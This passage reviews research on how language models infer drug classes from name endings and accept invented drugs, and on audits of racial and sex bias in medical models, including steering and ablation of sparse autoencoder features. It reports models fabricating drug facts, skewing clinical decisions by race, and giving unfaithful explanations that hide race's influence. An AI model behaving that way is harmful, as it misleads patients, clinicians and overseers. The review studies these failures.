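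Mo and colleagues repeated this with ten sets of made-up parts for each drug and averaged the scores. They classed a drug as having no signal if the total's average minus its standard deviation was 0.1 or less. Otherwise they assigned it to the part with the highest score, or to a mixed group if the two highest scores were less than 0.1 apart.

A model can know a drug well and still get a high ending score. Suppose a model knows ampicillin thoroughly and also guesses that dimicillin is a penicillin, giving the class definition a probability of 0.90 in both cases. The ending then accounts for most or all of the total, however much the model knows about ampicillin. The multiple-choice test is especially prone to this problem because its correct answer is only the definition of the class.

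### Most drugs gave no reliable signal

The researchers applied the method to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and Meditron3, a medical model built from that version of Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 653 drugs fell into each group:

| Model and test | No signal | Ending | Whole name | Stem | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, multiple choice | 384 | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 |
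| Olmo 3, open | 334 | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 250 | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5, open | 258 | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 242 | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 |
| Meditron3, open | 474 | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 |

For Olmo 3, 51% of the drugs had no signal in the open test, and the name's ending dominated for another 12%. In the multiple-choice test, the figures were 59% and 18%. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an article by Ai2, which developed Olmo, concludes that the model has less knowledge of drugs than it appears to have.

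The multiple-choice results support that conclusion. When Olmo 3 wrote out its choice, it picked the right definition for only 20.6% of the no-signal drugs, which is worse than guessing. This result is less surprising given that the list has only one drug for each ending and includes many obscure drugs. Thirty-seven of the names never appear in Olmo's training text.

The open results are harder to interpret. In its written answers, Olmo 3 treated 47.6% of the no-signal drugs as real, so the model sometimes recognises a drug that has no signal. The yes-or-no probability is also a rough measure of recognition, because the question asks whether a drug works for a condition. A model may recognise a drug and still give "No" a higher probability because doctors prefer another treatment.

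The researchers repeated the whole analysis with the invented drugs, such as dimicillin, in place of the real ones, and the results cast doubt on the ending's role in the open test. If the ending alone drives the answers for 80 drugs, many of their invented counterparts should still give a signal. In the multiple-choice test, 58% to 70% of the ending-driven drugs stayed in that group, but in the open test, all 653 invented names fell into the no-signal group for all three models.

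### Rare drugs and their endings

Olmo's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug's name appears in it. The counts ranged from zero to more than a million. For the drugs that had a signal, the researchers compared these counts with the drugs' scores, much as earlier studies had compared counts of hospital shorthand with accuracy.

In the multiple-choice test, rarer drugs had higher ending scores (a rank correlation of −0.21 between count and score) and more common drugs had higher whole-name scores (0.17). Both results held after accounting for how confidently the model recognised each real name. A model would produce this pattern if it relied more on the ending when its training data contained little about a drug.

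Ai2 reports this link without mentioning that it appeared in only one of the tests. In the open test, the correlation between frequency and the ending score was −0.06, which is not statistically significant. Results for rarer drugs depended more on their stems (−0.22), and the whole-name result was about the same as before (0.19).

These correlations are all weak. A rank correlation of −0.21 means frequency accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking of ending scores. The comparison also leaves out the no-signal drugs, which make up more than half of the list. The researchers did not retrain the model with some drugs made rarer, so another property of rare drugs could explain the pattern. They tested one such property, the way the software splits a name into tokens, and found that it was not significantly related to the ending score for any of the three models.

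Olmo's saved checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training, add some evidence about how the habit develops. Mo and colleagues used them to track how strongly the names of 50 ending-driven drugs and 50 whole-name drugs raised the probability of their class definitions. The ending-driven names and their invented counterparts began to raise it earlier than the whole-name drugs did. Olmo apparently learned what names with a shared ending have in common before it learned much about many individual drugs.

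### Confusing drugs of the same class

The ending of a drug's name can identify its class correctly and still lead a model to the wrong facts. The researchers examined 70 answers in which models had treated invented drugs as real, and checked every claim against information about real drugs. In 55 of the answers, at least some of the claims were true of a real drug. Often the model had presented the invented name as another name for that drug.

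The same thing can happen with real drugs. When asked whether antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis, Olmo 3 described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels and does not treat the underlying allergy. That description fits naphazoline. Antazoline is an antihistamine, and according to CDEK's *Active Ingredient History*, an entry in a drug database, it is an ingredient of eye drops for allergic conjunctivitis. The ending "-azoline" doesn't show which type of drug it is, because WHO uses it for both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels.

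Antazoline's ending score in the open test was 2.27 and its whole-name score was −1.52. An ending score above 1 means that, on average, the real ending on a made-up stem raised the probability of "Yes" by more than the real name did, so Olmo was more likely to say "Yes" to invented "-azoline" drugs than to antazoline itself. This fits the idea that the ending misled the model. However, eye drops usually combine antazoline with naphazoline, so the two names must often appear together in text, and that alone could make a model confuse them.

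Olmo got the broad class of seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, right but the details wrong, giving it the molecular targets and breast cancer trials of other "-ciclib" drugs. Mo and colleagues judge Olmo's descriptions of minocycline and zolpidem, two drugs with high whole-name scores, to be correct. However, the zolpidem description mentions an extended-release version called "Zolpimistine", which appears to be made up. Because the researchers chose these four cases as illustrations, the cases do not show how common such errors are.

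Readers can rarely tell from the wording of an answer that a drug is invented. For 70 ending-driven drugs, Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their multiple-choice answers about the corresponding invented names. Qwen2.5 chose the class definition 41 times and mentioned the ending in eight of those explanations. Meditron3 chose it 42 times and mentioned the ending twice. Olmo 3 chose it 26 times and mentioned the ending more often, in 12 explanations. But in the open test, Olmo 3 expressed uncertainty in 27.1% of the answers that accepted an invented drug and 28.3% of those that accepted a real one, so its hedging did not help distinguish invented drugs from real ones.

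### Where the ending takes effect inside the model

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model a name's ending influences the answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. They ran the model on a question about a name with a real ending, such as dimicillin, and saved the activations. They then ran it on the same question about a meaningless name, replacing the activations for one token at one layer with the saved ones. If the probability of the class definition rose, the saved activations carried information from the ending that affects the answer. This method requires all versions of a name to have the same number of tokens, which left 168 sets of names covering 56 endings.

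In Olmo 3, which has 32 layers, patching had a large effect at the last token of the drug's name, roughly between layers 2 and 10, and at the last token of the whole prompt, in later layers. The model seems to compute the drug's class at the end of the name and then pass it to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. The first location is partly a consequence of the design, since the last token of the name is usually part of the ending. The layers are more informative because they show when the information moves to the end of the prompt. Patching in a real stem instead of a real ending had much less effect.

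For ending-driven drugs, activations from the invented name worked almost as well as those from the real one, while for whole-name drugs the real name's activations had a larger effect. This agrees with the scores, although the researchers had used the same scores to sort the drugs.

Mo and colleagues also searched Olmo's activations for a single direction that separates the invented names it accepts from those it rejects. Pushing the activations along this direction at layer 8 made the model reject 84% of the names it had strongly accepted. Pushing them the other way made it accept 76% of the names it had strongly rejected. A random direction had almost no effect. They interpret the direction as the model's reliance on endings. It could equally be a general estimate of whether a name is real, because every name in the test had a real ending and the names differed only in whether the model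 accepted them.

### Medical fine-tuning and reasoning training

Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1 are both medical versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so comparing them with the original suggests what medical training changed. In Meditron3, it changed very little on multiple-choice questions. The drug name's ending dominated for 206 drugs in Qwen2.5 and 204 in Meditron3, and patching had the strongest effects within the drug's name in similar early layers of both models.

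On the open questions, however, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1 often treated real, invented and meaningless names alike as medicines. Many drugs had no signal in Meditron3's open test because the model leaned towards "Yes" even for meaningless names. In the written answers, Qwen2.5 treated 74% of real drugs and 36% of invented drugs with real endings as real, compared with 86% and 71% for Meditron3. These overall rates weight the paper's results by the number of drugs in each group. Medical training had made the model somewhat more likely to accept real drugs and far more likely to accept invented ones, so the gap between them shrank from 38 points to 15.

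Medical fine-tuning seems to have added this failure to an existing habit that it otherwise left unchanged. One possible reason is that medical training questions nearly always concern real drugs, so a model never learns to answer that a drug does not exist. Nobody has tested this by adding questions about invented drugs to Meditron3's training data. The study's name tests also did not include the base version of Qwen2.5, so they cannot show what effect the earlier alignment had.

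Training a model to reason seems to help, at least outside medical models. In the tests with bare questions and everyday words, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B was the most cautious model and Meditron3 the least. The two versions of Olmo differ in several stages of training, so the comparison cannot show which stage made the reasoning version more careful. Asking models to think before answering also made them accept fewer invented drugs, but they rejected slightly more real ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that writes out its reasoning, still accepted invented names of every kind.

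### When the shortcut is a sound inference

Ai2 points out that relying on an ending isn't necessarily a problem, because endings carry information. WHO designed them to do so. A pharmacist who saw "dimicillin" on a prescription would also suspect a penicillin and would be right to ask about allergies. WHO adds 120 to 150 names a year, so models will regularly encounter drugs newer than their training text, and the ending may then be the best evidence available.

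Inferring a drug's class from the ending of its name is reasonable if the guess is cautious. It is harder to defend for exceptions such as stanozolol, or vinblastine, a chemotherapy drug with the "-astine" ending of antihistamines. It also can't justify the borrowed trial results for seliciclib, because a name's ending doesn't indicate trial results. And a pharmacist would check whether dimicillin exists before advising anyone to take it, whereas the models often described its use without checking.

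Endings are only part of the reason that models accept drugs that don't exist. Meditron3 accepted names like "dimiglimto", which have no real drug ending. In *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which Mo and colleagues cite, models mistook the names of Pokémon in medication lists for real drugs. A model that tends to accept whatever a question assumes will make this mistake with almost any name.

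It is unclear how far the results extend to the strongest models. The researchers calculated the scores only for models with about 7 billion parameters, and doing so requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. The first experiment included commercial models, but only smaller, cheaper ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Larger models inferred more from endings in the multiple-choice test, so size alone does not stop models from relying on endings. They may also have learned more about each real drug, but a question about the drug's class would not show this.

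## Auditing how models describe and treat patients of different groups

A patient's race or sex can change a model's answer, just as a drug's name can. Researchers look for this in two ways. In a generation audit, they ask a model to invent many patients with the same disease, count the patients by race and sex, and compare the totals with health statistics. In a decision audit, they write counterfactual pairs, such as the same case of chest pain in a man and in a woman, and compare the diagnoses or treatments the model suggests. Both methods need only the model's answers, so they work on commercial models whose training text and probabilities are secret.

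### GPT-4's invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used both designs in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, and several later audits follow their methods. For each of 18 diseases, they gave GPT-4 ten prompts asking for a short description of a patient and ran each prompt 100 times. They then compared the 1,000 descriptions with published estimates of each group's share of US patients with that disease. Hansen and colleagues compared these same invented patients with RedPajama.

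GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in how common diseases are among groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis cases GPT-4 wrote, 966 described a Black patient and 810 a Black woman. Among the cases that specified a sex, 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. GPT-4 generally wrote too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where it wrote too many. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote more male patients than female ones.

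Mentioning the United States in the prompt made little difference to the patients GPT-4 described, while mentioning Canada or Norway produced many more White patients for most diseases. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group barely changed the results. Telling it to avoid bias led it to over-represent women and Black patients for every disease. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 also made little difference, which suggests that each prompt had nearly fixed the patient's race and sex before any random sampling.

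The skew depends on the disease. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024) found that three chatbots did not over-represent Black or Hispanic patients in the cases they invented for any cancer the paper covered. Zack and colleagues had also found that the share of Black patients in GPT-4's cases was close to the real figure for colon cancer, but not for prostate cancer.

### Reasoning models on the same 18 diseases

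In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the generation audit on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They ran ten prompts for each of 18 diseases 100 times on each model, producing 36,000 cases. For each disease, they subtracted a group's published share of patients from its share of the model's cases. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the published figure was 40%, the misrepresentation would be +20 points. They treated differences of more than 20 points in either direction as large enough to matter.

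| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points for at least one racial group | 12 of 18 (67%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points by sex | 12 of 18 (67%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Median gap for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |

The models mostly under-represented the other racial groups. The median gap for White patients was −8 points in o3-mini and −21 in DeepSeek-R1, and the medians for Hispanic and Asian patients were also negative. But DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Hispanic patients by 53 points for one disease and Asian patients by 47 points for one disease. The difference between the racial mix and the published figures was statistically significant for all 18 diseases, but with 1,000 cases per disease even a small gap would be, so the size of the gaps is more informative.

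Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier study instead of running the model again, and their own prompts specified a US population. They argue that specifying the US should have brought the new models closer to US statistics, making the comparison conservative. That argument is weak, because mentioning the United States had made little difference to GPT-4. For the same reason, the changed prompts are unlikely to explain why the median gap for Black patients was two to three times as large in the new models. The increase from 12 diseases to 14 or 16 could easily be noise. The audit provides no evidence that reasoning training improved the mix of patients, and some evidence that the newer models are worse.

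Docking and colleagues also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. When choosing a patient's race or sex, the model wrote that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but never cited figures. They suggest that writing out such associations may strengthen them. Testing this would require running the same model with its reasoning switched off, which they did not do.

### Is a typical patient a stereotype?

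Each of the 1,000 requests is for a single patient, so a model that always describes the most common kind of patient gives a reasonable answer every time. Taken together, though, its answers exaggerate how common that kind of patient is. Docking and colleagues accept that the models may be producing prototypes rather than a representative sample.

This defence fits the results for sex better than the results for race. Both reasoning models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex has more patients, as the defence predicts. But they wrote too few White patients for at least half of the diseases. Choosing the most common race would usually have produced too many, because White people are by far the largest group in the United States.

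The phrase "more prevalent in" suggests a different explanation, which is that the model confuses a group's disease rate with its share of patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else. Black people are about 12% of the population, so they would make up 36/(36 + 88), or 29%, of the patients. White people are 58% of the population, so the disease would have to be almost five times as common among Black people before Black patients outnumbered White patients. A model that goes from "more prevalent in Black people" to "the patient is Black" therefore doesn't describe the most common kind of patient, and the patients it describes aren't a representative sample. Twenty chains of thought are too few to show how often this happens.

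Chinese models show no consistent pattern either. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on three diseases. Baichuan generated no patients from ethnic minorities, which fits the prototype defence, since roughly 90% of real patients are Han Chinese. But 20% of Qwen's hypertension patients came from minorities, twice the real share. About 80% of China's hypertension patients have little schooling, compared with 91% of Ernie's and 18% of Qwen's. According to the abstract, the models consistently over-represented educated and well-paid patients, but Ernie's cases of hypertension and diabetes show the opposite.

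The strength of the prototype defence depends on how the cases are used. A lecturer who needs one example of sarcoidosis can reasonably make the patient a Black woman. But a medical school that built a whole question bank this way would teach students to overlook the disease in everyone else, and a developer who trained another model on these cases would pass on the skew. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier cases or telling it to match the real distribution. Telling GPT-4 to consider prevalence had failed, perhaps because a model that writes one case at a time cannot track how many patients from each group it has already described.

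### Race-based medicine

A model can also state false beliefs about race outright. Race-based medicine treats race as a biological trait that should change a diagnosis, measurement or treatment. For example, older equations for kidney function included a correction for Black patients. US kidney specialists abandoned that correction in 2021.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about such beliefs, five times each. Every model gave some race-based answers. In one answer, GPT-4 gave normal lung function as 10–15% lower in Black people. All four models gave race-based answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned a Black patient, but none did when it left race out. For kidney function, however, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old race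 correction even when the question did not mention race.

All four models wrongly said that Black and White people differ in skin thickness, but all correctly denied that White people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the answers on the most sensitive subjects. Pretraining text could explain this equally well. The claim about brains is notorious, so people have probably rebutted it many times, as they have the myth that vaccines cause autism, whereas few have rebutted the claim about skin.

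These models are long out of date. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) tested two of Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2 answered correctly on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race, but the researchers still found some of the behaviours that Omiye and colleagues had reported. Raters also disagreed about what counts as bias, and no more than three of the five ever flagged the same answer. When they had a preference, experts in health equity favoured Med-PaLM 2's answers and physicians favoured Med-PaLM's.

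### The same case with a different patient

A model that writes stereotyped stories may still treat patients equally, so its decisions need to be tested separately. Zack and colleagues chose 19 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for clinicians, in which race and sex should not affect the list of likely diagnoses. They gave GPT-4 each case 25 times for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups.

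The patient's group significantly changed where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of the 19 cases. In one, a sexually active teenager has a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every White patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the others it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. In another case, about a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic disorder higher for women than for men (an average rank of 7.5 against 8.6). That difference would probably matter less in practice, because GPT-4 ranked the clot first for everyone.

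GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT scan, less often for Black patients (34% of responses) than for White patients (43%). Differences in referrals to specialists were not significant. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men. Cardiologists had not shown this gap in an earlier study of the same case.

Some differences did not follow the familiar stereotype. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's average agreement that a patient was exaggerating their pain was 3.84 for a White man and 2.24 for a Black woman. No group did worse across all the diagnostic cases. GPT-4 also did not consistently rank the right disease higher for groups in which that disease is more common, so a sensible use of disease rates does not explain the results.

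The Chinese study used the same 19 cases and varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. It found no significant differences in imaging. The models referred uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, compared with gaps of about one point for ethnicity and income. Most of the insurance gap came from Qwen. The researchers interpret these referrals as a way of turning patients away, although a model may instead be sending uninsured patients somewhere cheaper. Gaps in single cases can be much larger than the averages. When the right diagnosis was a panic attack, Qwen included it in its top three for 98.3% of patients with little education and 30.8% of those with a degree.

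### Emergency triage

Emergency department nurses give each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took real emergency records, made 12 versions of each with different combinations of race and sex, and asked seven models for the level. They assumed that all 12 versions should get the same answer because current US triage guidelines have no rules based on race or sex.

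The largest gaps favoured minorities. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. This is still a failure, because a patient who gains priority without a medical reason can delay care for someone sicker. But the usual complaint about care in the United States is the opposite, and Lee and colleagues call the result puzzling.

They also overstate their results. Their figures show no significant differences for o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and White men came last, or tied for last, in three of the seven models. Yet they write that every model showed a significant bias and that White men came last in all of them.

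The triage result for o3-mini is the best evidence that a model can write patient stories with skewed demographics and still treat patients of different groups alike. In the generation audit, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by 44 points in the median disease. The two tests differ in more than the task, since the triage patients had whatever complaints brought them to hospital and o3-mini ran at a low reasoning setting. Even so, a clinic could not have predicted one result from the other.

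Reasoning seems to help in triage, whereas Docking and colleagues suspect that it does harm when a model invents patients. When Lee and colleagues asked four of the models to reason before answering, the gap between the most and least favoured profiles shrank in all four. In GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level, though some differences remained significant. Both groups can be right, because a model that invents a patient has to choose a race and so reasons about which groups have the disease, while a model doing triage is given the race and can reason about blood pressure and symptoms.

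### Studies that found no difference

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, had four models write discharge instructions for 100 hospital visits by patients with HIV, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. Tone, reading level, length and common words hardly varied. But these measures would miss many harmful differences, such as one patient's instructions leaving out a follow-up appointment.

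*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reports that ten of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity found bias. Its own summary of the studies does not support that count, because it lists three with no significant racial difference: an earlier study by Hanna's group and two studies of GPT-4's diagnoses. The reviewers warn that journals publish fewer null results, so the true proportion of studies that find bias may be lower still.

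### When the difference between groups is real

Race is sometimes relevant to risk, so an audit that expects identical answers across groups can penalise a correct answer. Childhood obesity is a hard case because its rate in the United States is higher among Black and Hispanic children than among White children, largely for social reasons. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) described two ten-year-olds who differed in one characteristic, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked seven models which child had the higher risk of obesity. They repeated the question for six topics, such as diet and sleep.

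When both children had a risk factor, such as too little sleep, six of the seven models chose the Black child over the White child for at least four subjects. DeepSeek and Gemini did so for all six. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, answered for every subject that the risk was equal. The models agreed most when the children differed in income, choosing the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons.

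Whether these answers are biased depends on what "all other conditions are equal" covers. If it includes income, diet and neighbourhood, it removes most of the reasons for the racial gap, and "equal" is the better answer. If it covers only the details in the prompt, a model may reasonably start from the rate in each group. Wang and colleagues note that a model that never mentions real differences could withhold useful information about risk. The question also requires a comparison that few parents or doctors would make, so the study provides little evidence about the advice a model would give to one family.

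Zack and colleagues' sore-throat case raises the same issue, because rates of sexually transmitted infections differ between groups. But every version describes a teenager with the same symptoms, which point to mononucleosis, and those details should outweigh a group's average infection rate.

### How a doctor describes the patient

Clinical notes can bias a model without mentioning race. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatising ones. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to a remark that the patient "is insisting" on it. They also varied the patients' names, ages and other characteristics, including race for three of the diseases. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans.

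All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single such sentence shifted decisions significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the strongest effect on treatment. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's demographics did, although part of that difference may arise because a note could contain 21 loaded phrases but only one label for race.

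The medical facts did not stay quite the same in every phrase, although Huang and colleagues say they did. One stigmatising version calls a patient "narcotic dependent", while the neutral version says that he usually needs opioids for eight to ten pain crises a year. Dependence is a separate medical claim that a doctor might act on. More intensive care is also not always better. For knee pain, the top score went to ordering an MRI scan and referring the patient to a surgeon.

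More reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, at least in the most affected model for each disease. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, so the models apparently failed to detect some of the phrases that influenced them.

Counterfactual pairs that change only the patient's race can miss bias from words correlated with race. In Keeling's example, words such as "non-compliant" appear more often in the hospital notes of Black patients. A model that recommends less care whenever a note contains such a word, whatever the patient's race, would pass the test. But in a real hospital, it would recommend less care more often for Black patients.

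### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

None of these studies compared a base model with its aligned version, so they cannot show which stage of training produced a pattern. The prompt can also contribute to a pattern. For example, Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to include demographic details, so it could not leave race out.

Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training caused the preference for minorities in triage. This is plausible, because a model that merely imitated past care would be more likely to disadvantage them. However, GPT-4 overcorrected in a similar way without additional training when Zack and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling it to avoid bias. Commercial chatbots can also run with instructions that users never see. Wang and colleagues chose to test the public websites because parents would use them too, but the settings there are undocumented and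 can change without notice.

ChatGPT's answers about obesity are just as ambiguous. It treated Black and White children as equal every time but chose the low-income child for five of the six subjects, so it was not avoiding comparisons in general. Alignment may have taught it to be careful about race in particular, or it may have taken "all other conditions are equal" literally for race but not for income. Asking the same model for 100 stories about children with obesity would show whether it still associates obesity with race in another task. If it does, alignment may have masked the association, but showing that would also require the base model, which OpenAI has not released.

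## Examining associations inside the model

ChatGPT treated Black and White children equally in the obesity study, but the model could still associate obesity with race. Further questions could reveal such an association, but nobody can try every wording. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes.

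### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

Mo and colleagues studied drug names with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. Researchers use other methods to find out what activations represent. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, researchers can run the model on thousands of hospital notes, save the activations and train a probe to predict each patient's race from them. If the probe works on new notes, the activations contain information about race, although the model may not use it.

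A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually helps to represent many subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that converts activations into a form people can read more easily. It turns the list of activations for each token into a much longer list of "features", then rebuilds the original list from them. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and large numbers of active features. As a result, most features are zero for any given token, and many features each respond to one recognisable subject, such as dialysis. Nobody chooses these subjects in advance, so a person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

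Steering and ablation test whether a feature affects the model's output. In steering, researchers pause the model at one layer, translate its activations into features, raise the value of one feature, translate the features back into activations and let the remaining layers run. Ablation follows the same steps but sets the feature to zero. If the output changes, the feature has a causal effect, at least under those conditions.

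### A feature that predicts Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied these methods to two instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, through each model and through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. They recorded each feature's highest value in every summary, then trained a probe on these values to tell Black patients from White ones. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the probe could not simply look for the word "Black".

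In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity. In a random pair of one Black and one White patient, its value was higher for the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% by chance.

The feature responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

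Choosing the feature by how well it predicts race may have favoured this mixture. If one hospital's notes mention jail more often for Black patients, a feature that responds to both race and jail will predict race better than one that responds to race alone, so the probe will rank it higher. The smaller model had two other features for the terms "African" and "African-American", but neither was the top predictor. The chosen feature's associations are real, but the feature may not be typical of how the model represents Black patients.

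Feature labels also need care, because they can be wrong for clinical text. A public catalogue described one Gemma feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacement. Another, labelled as being about highways, responded to "bypass" and to blood flow. Ahsan and Wallace had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels from clinical text, which fitted better, but one of them referred to Russian patients when the feature responded to ethnicity in general.

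### Strengthening the feature

To test whether the feature affects judgements, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

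The prompt told the model to begin with the patient's race, then answer "Yes" or "No", then explain. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that the note did not mention race and answered "No". After steering, it wrote "African American" and answered "Yes", citing the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. No explanation from either model gave race as a reason. Ahsan and Wallace call this an unfaithful chain of thought, meaning the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

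The omission is striking because the model had just named the patient's race. But the model wrote the explanation after its answer, so it is better evidence about how models justify answers than about the reasoning they write before deciding. A clinician reading such a justification would still have no warning that race had affected the answer.

The increases of 51 and 80 points are closer to the largest effect the feature can have in fluent text than to the effect of an ordinary mention of race, because of how Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength. They tried many strengths on 100 other cases and scored each by dividing the share of "Yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This method favours strengths that produce many "Yes" answers.

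They also describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. But the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and jail, so strengthening it may have directly added a suggestion of violence. In the larger model, only 78% of the steered outputs named the patient as Black, yet "Yes" answers rose by 80 points, so at least a few of them must have come with some other statement about race. Writing "Black" into the notes and asking the same question would have been a more natural test of race alone.

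The White features are an imperfect control because they come from later layers, where a change affects fewer subsequent layers. Ahsan and Wallace used later layers because the White features in the middle layers responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

Steering can also push a model into a state that no real text would produce. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) changed the activity of individual units in three instruction-tuned models that were guessing patients' race from indirect cues in clinical notes, such as the language a patient spoke. Before the change, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. A moderate change corrected about 80% of the errors they tested. In Qwen2.5 7B, a moderate change corrected all the tested errors, but a change four times as strong made the model answer "Unknown" 63% of the time. Ahsan and Wallace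 checked that their steered text stayed fluent, which rules out an obvious breakdown but not a subtler one.

### From the base model to the tuned one

Google's researchers trained the autoencoders on the base versions of Gemma 2, but Ahsan and Wallace used them on the instruction-tuned versions. A feature learned from the base model still responded to African-American ethnicity in the tuned model, and strengthening it made the tuned model describe patients as Black. Instruction tuning evidently left this part of the model's representation of race largely intact.

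That is good evidence that a representation persisted, but weaker evidence that a harmful association did. Ahsan and Wallace recorded the feature's responses to cocaine and jail in the tuned models and steered only those models. The base model might have linked the feature to belligerence more strongly, less strongly or not at all. Running the same notes through both versions and steering both in the same way would settle this, and anyone could do it because Gemma's base weights are public.

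The association also still showed up in ordinary tests after tuning. The models largely refused to describe someone who currently used cocaine, so Ahsan and Wallace asked for patients with a history of cocaine abuse instead. Of the patients the smaller tuned model invented, 88% were Black.

### Removing the feature

If a feature causes a bias, ablating the feature (switching it off) might repair the model. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients, in the style of the audit by Zack and colleagues, with 500 cases for each condition. They compared ablation with adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to avoid stereotyped demographics.

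| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With the prompt | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the prompt every time, although the researchers had picked conditions to which the feature responds strongly. The study does not compare the results with real patients, so it does not show how much skew remained. Black people make up about 12% of the US population, so they would make up 46% of people with a history of cocaine abuse only if that history were about six times as common among them as among everyone else.

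Ablation had much less effect on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace took accounts of real hospital stays, added that the patient was Black or White, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain relief. For each case, they subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes", then compared the results for Black and White patients. A gap of 0.51 means the odds of "Yes" were about 1.67 times as high for the Black patient as for the White patient.

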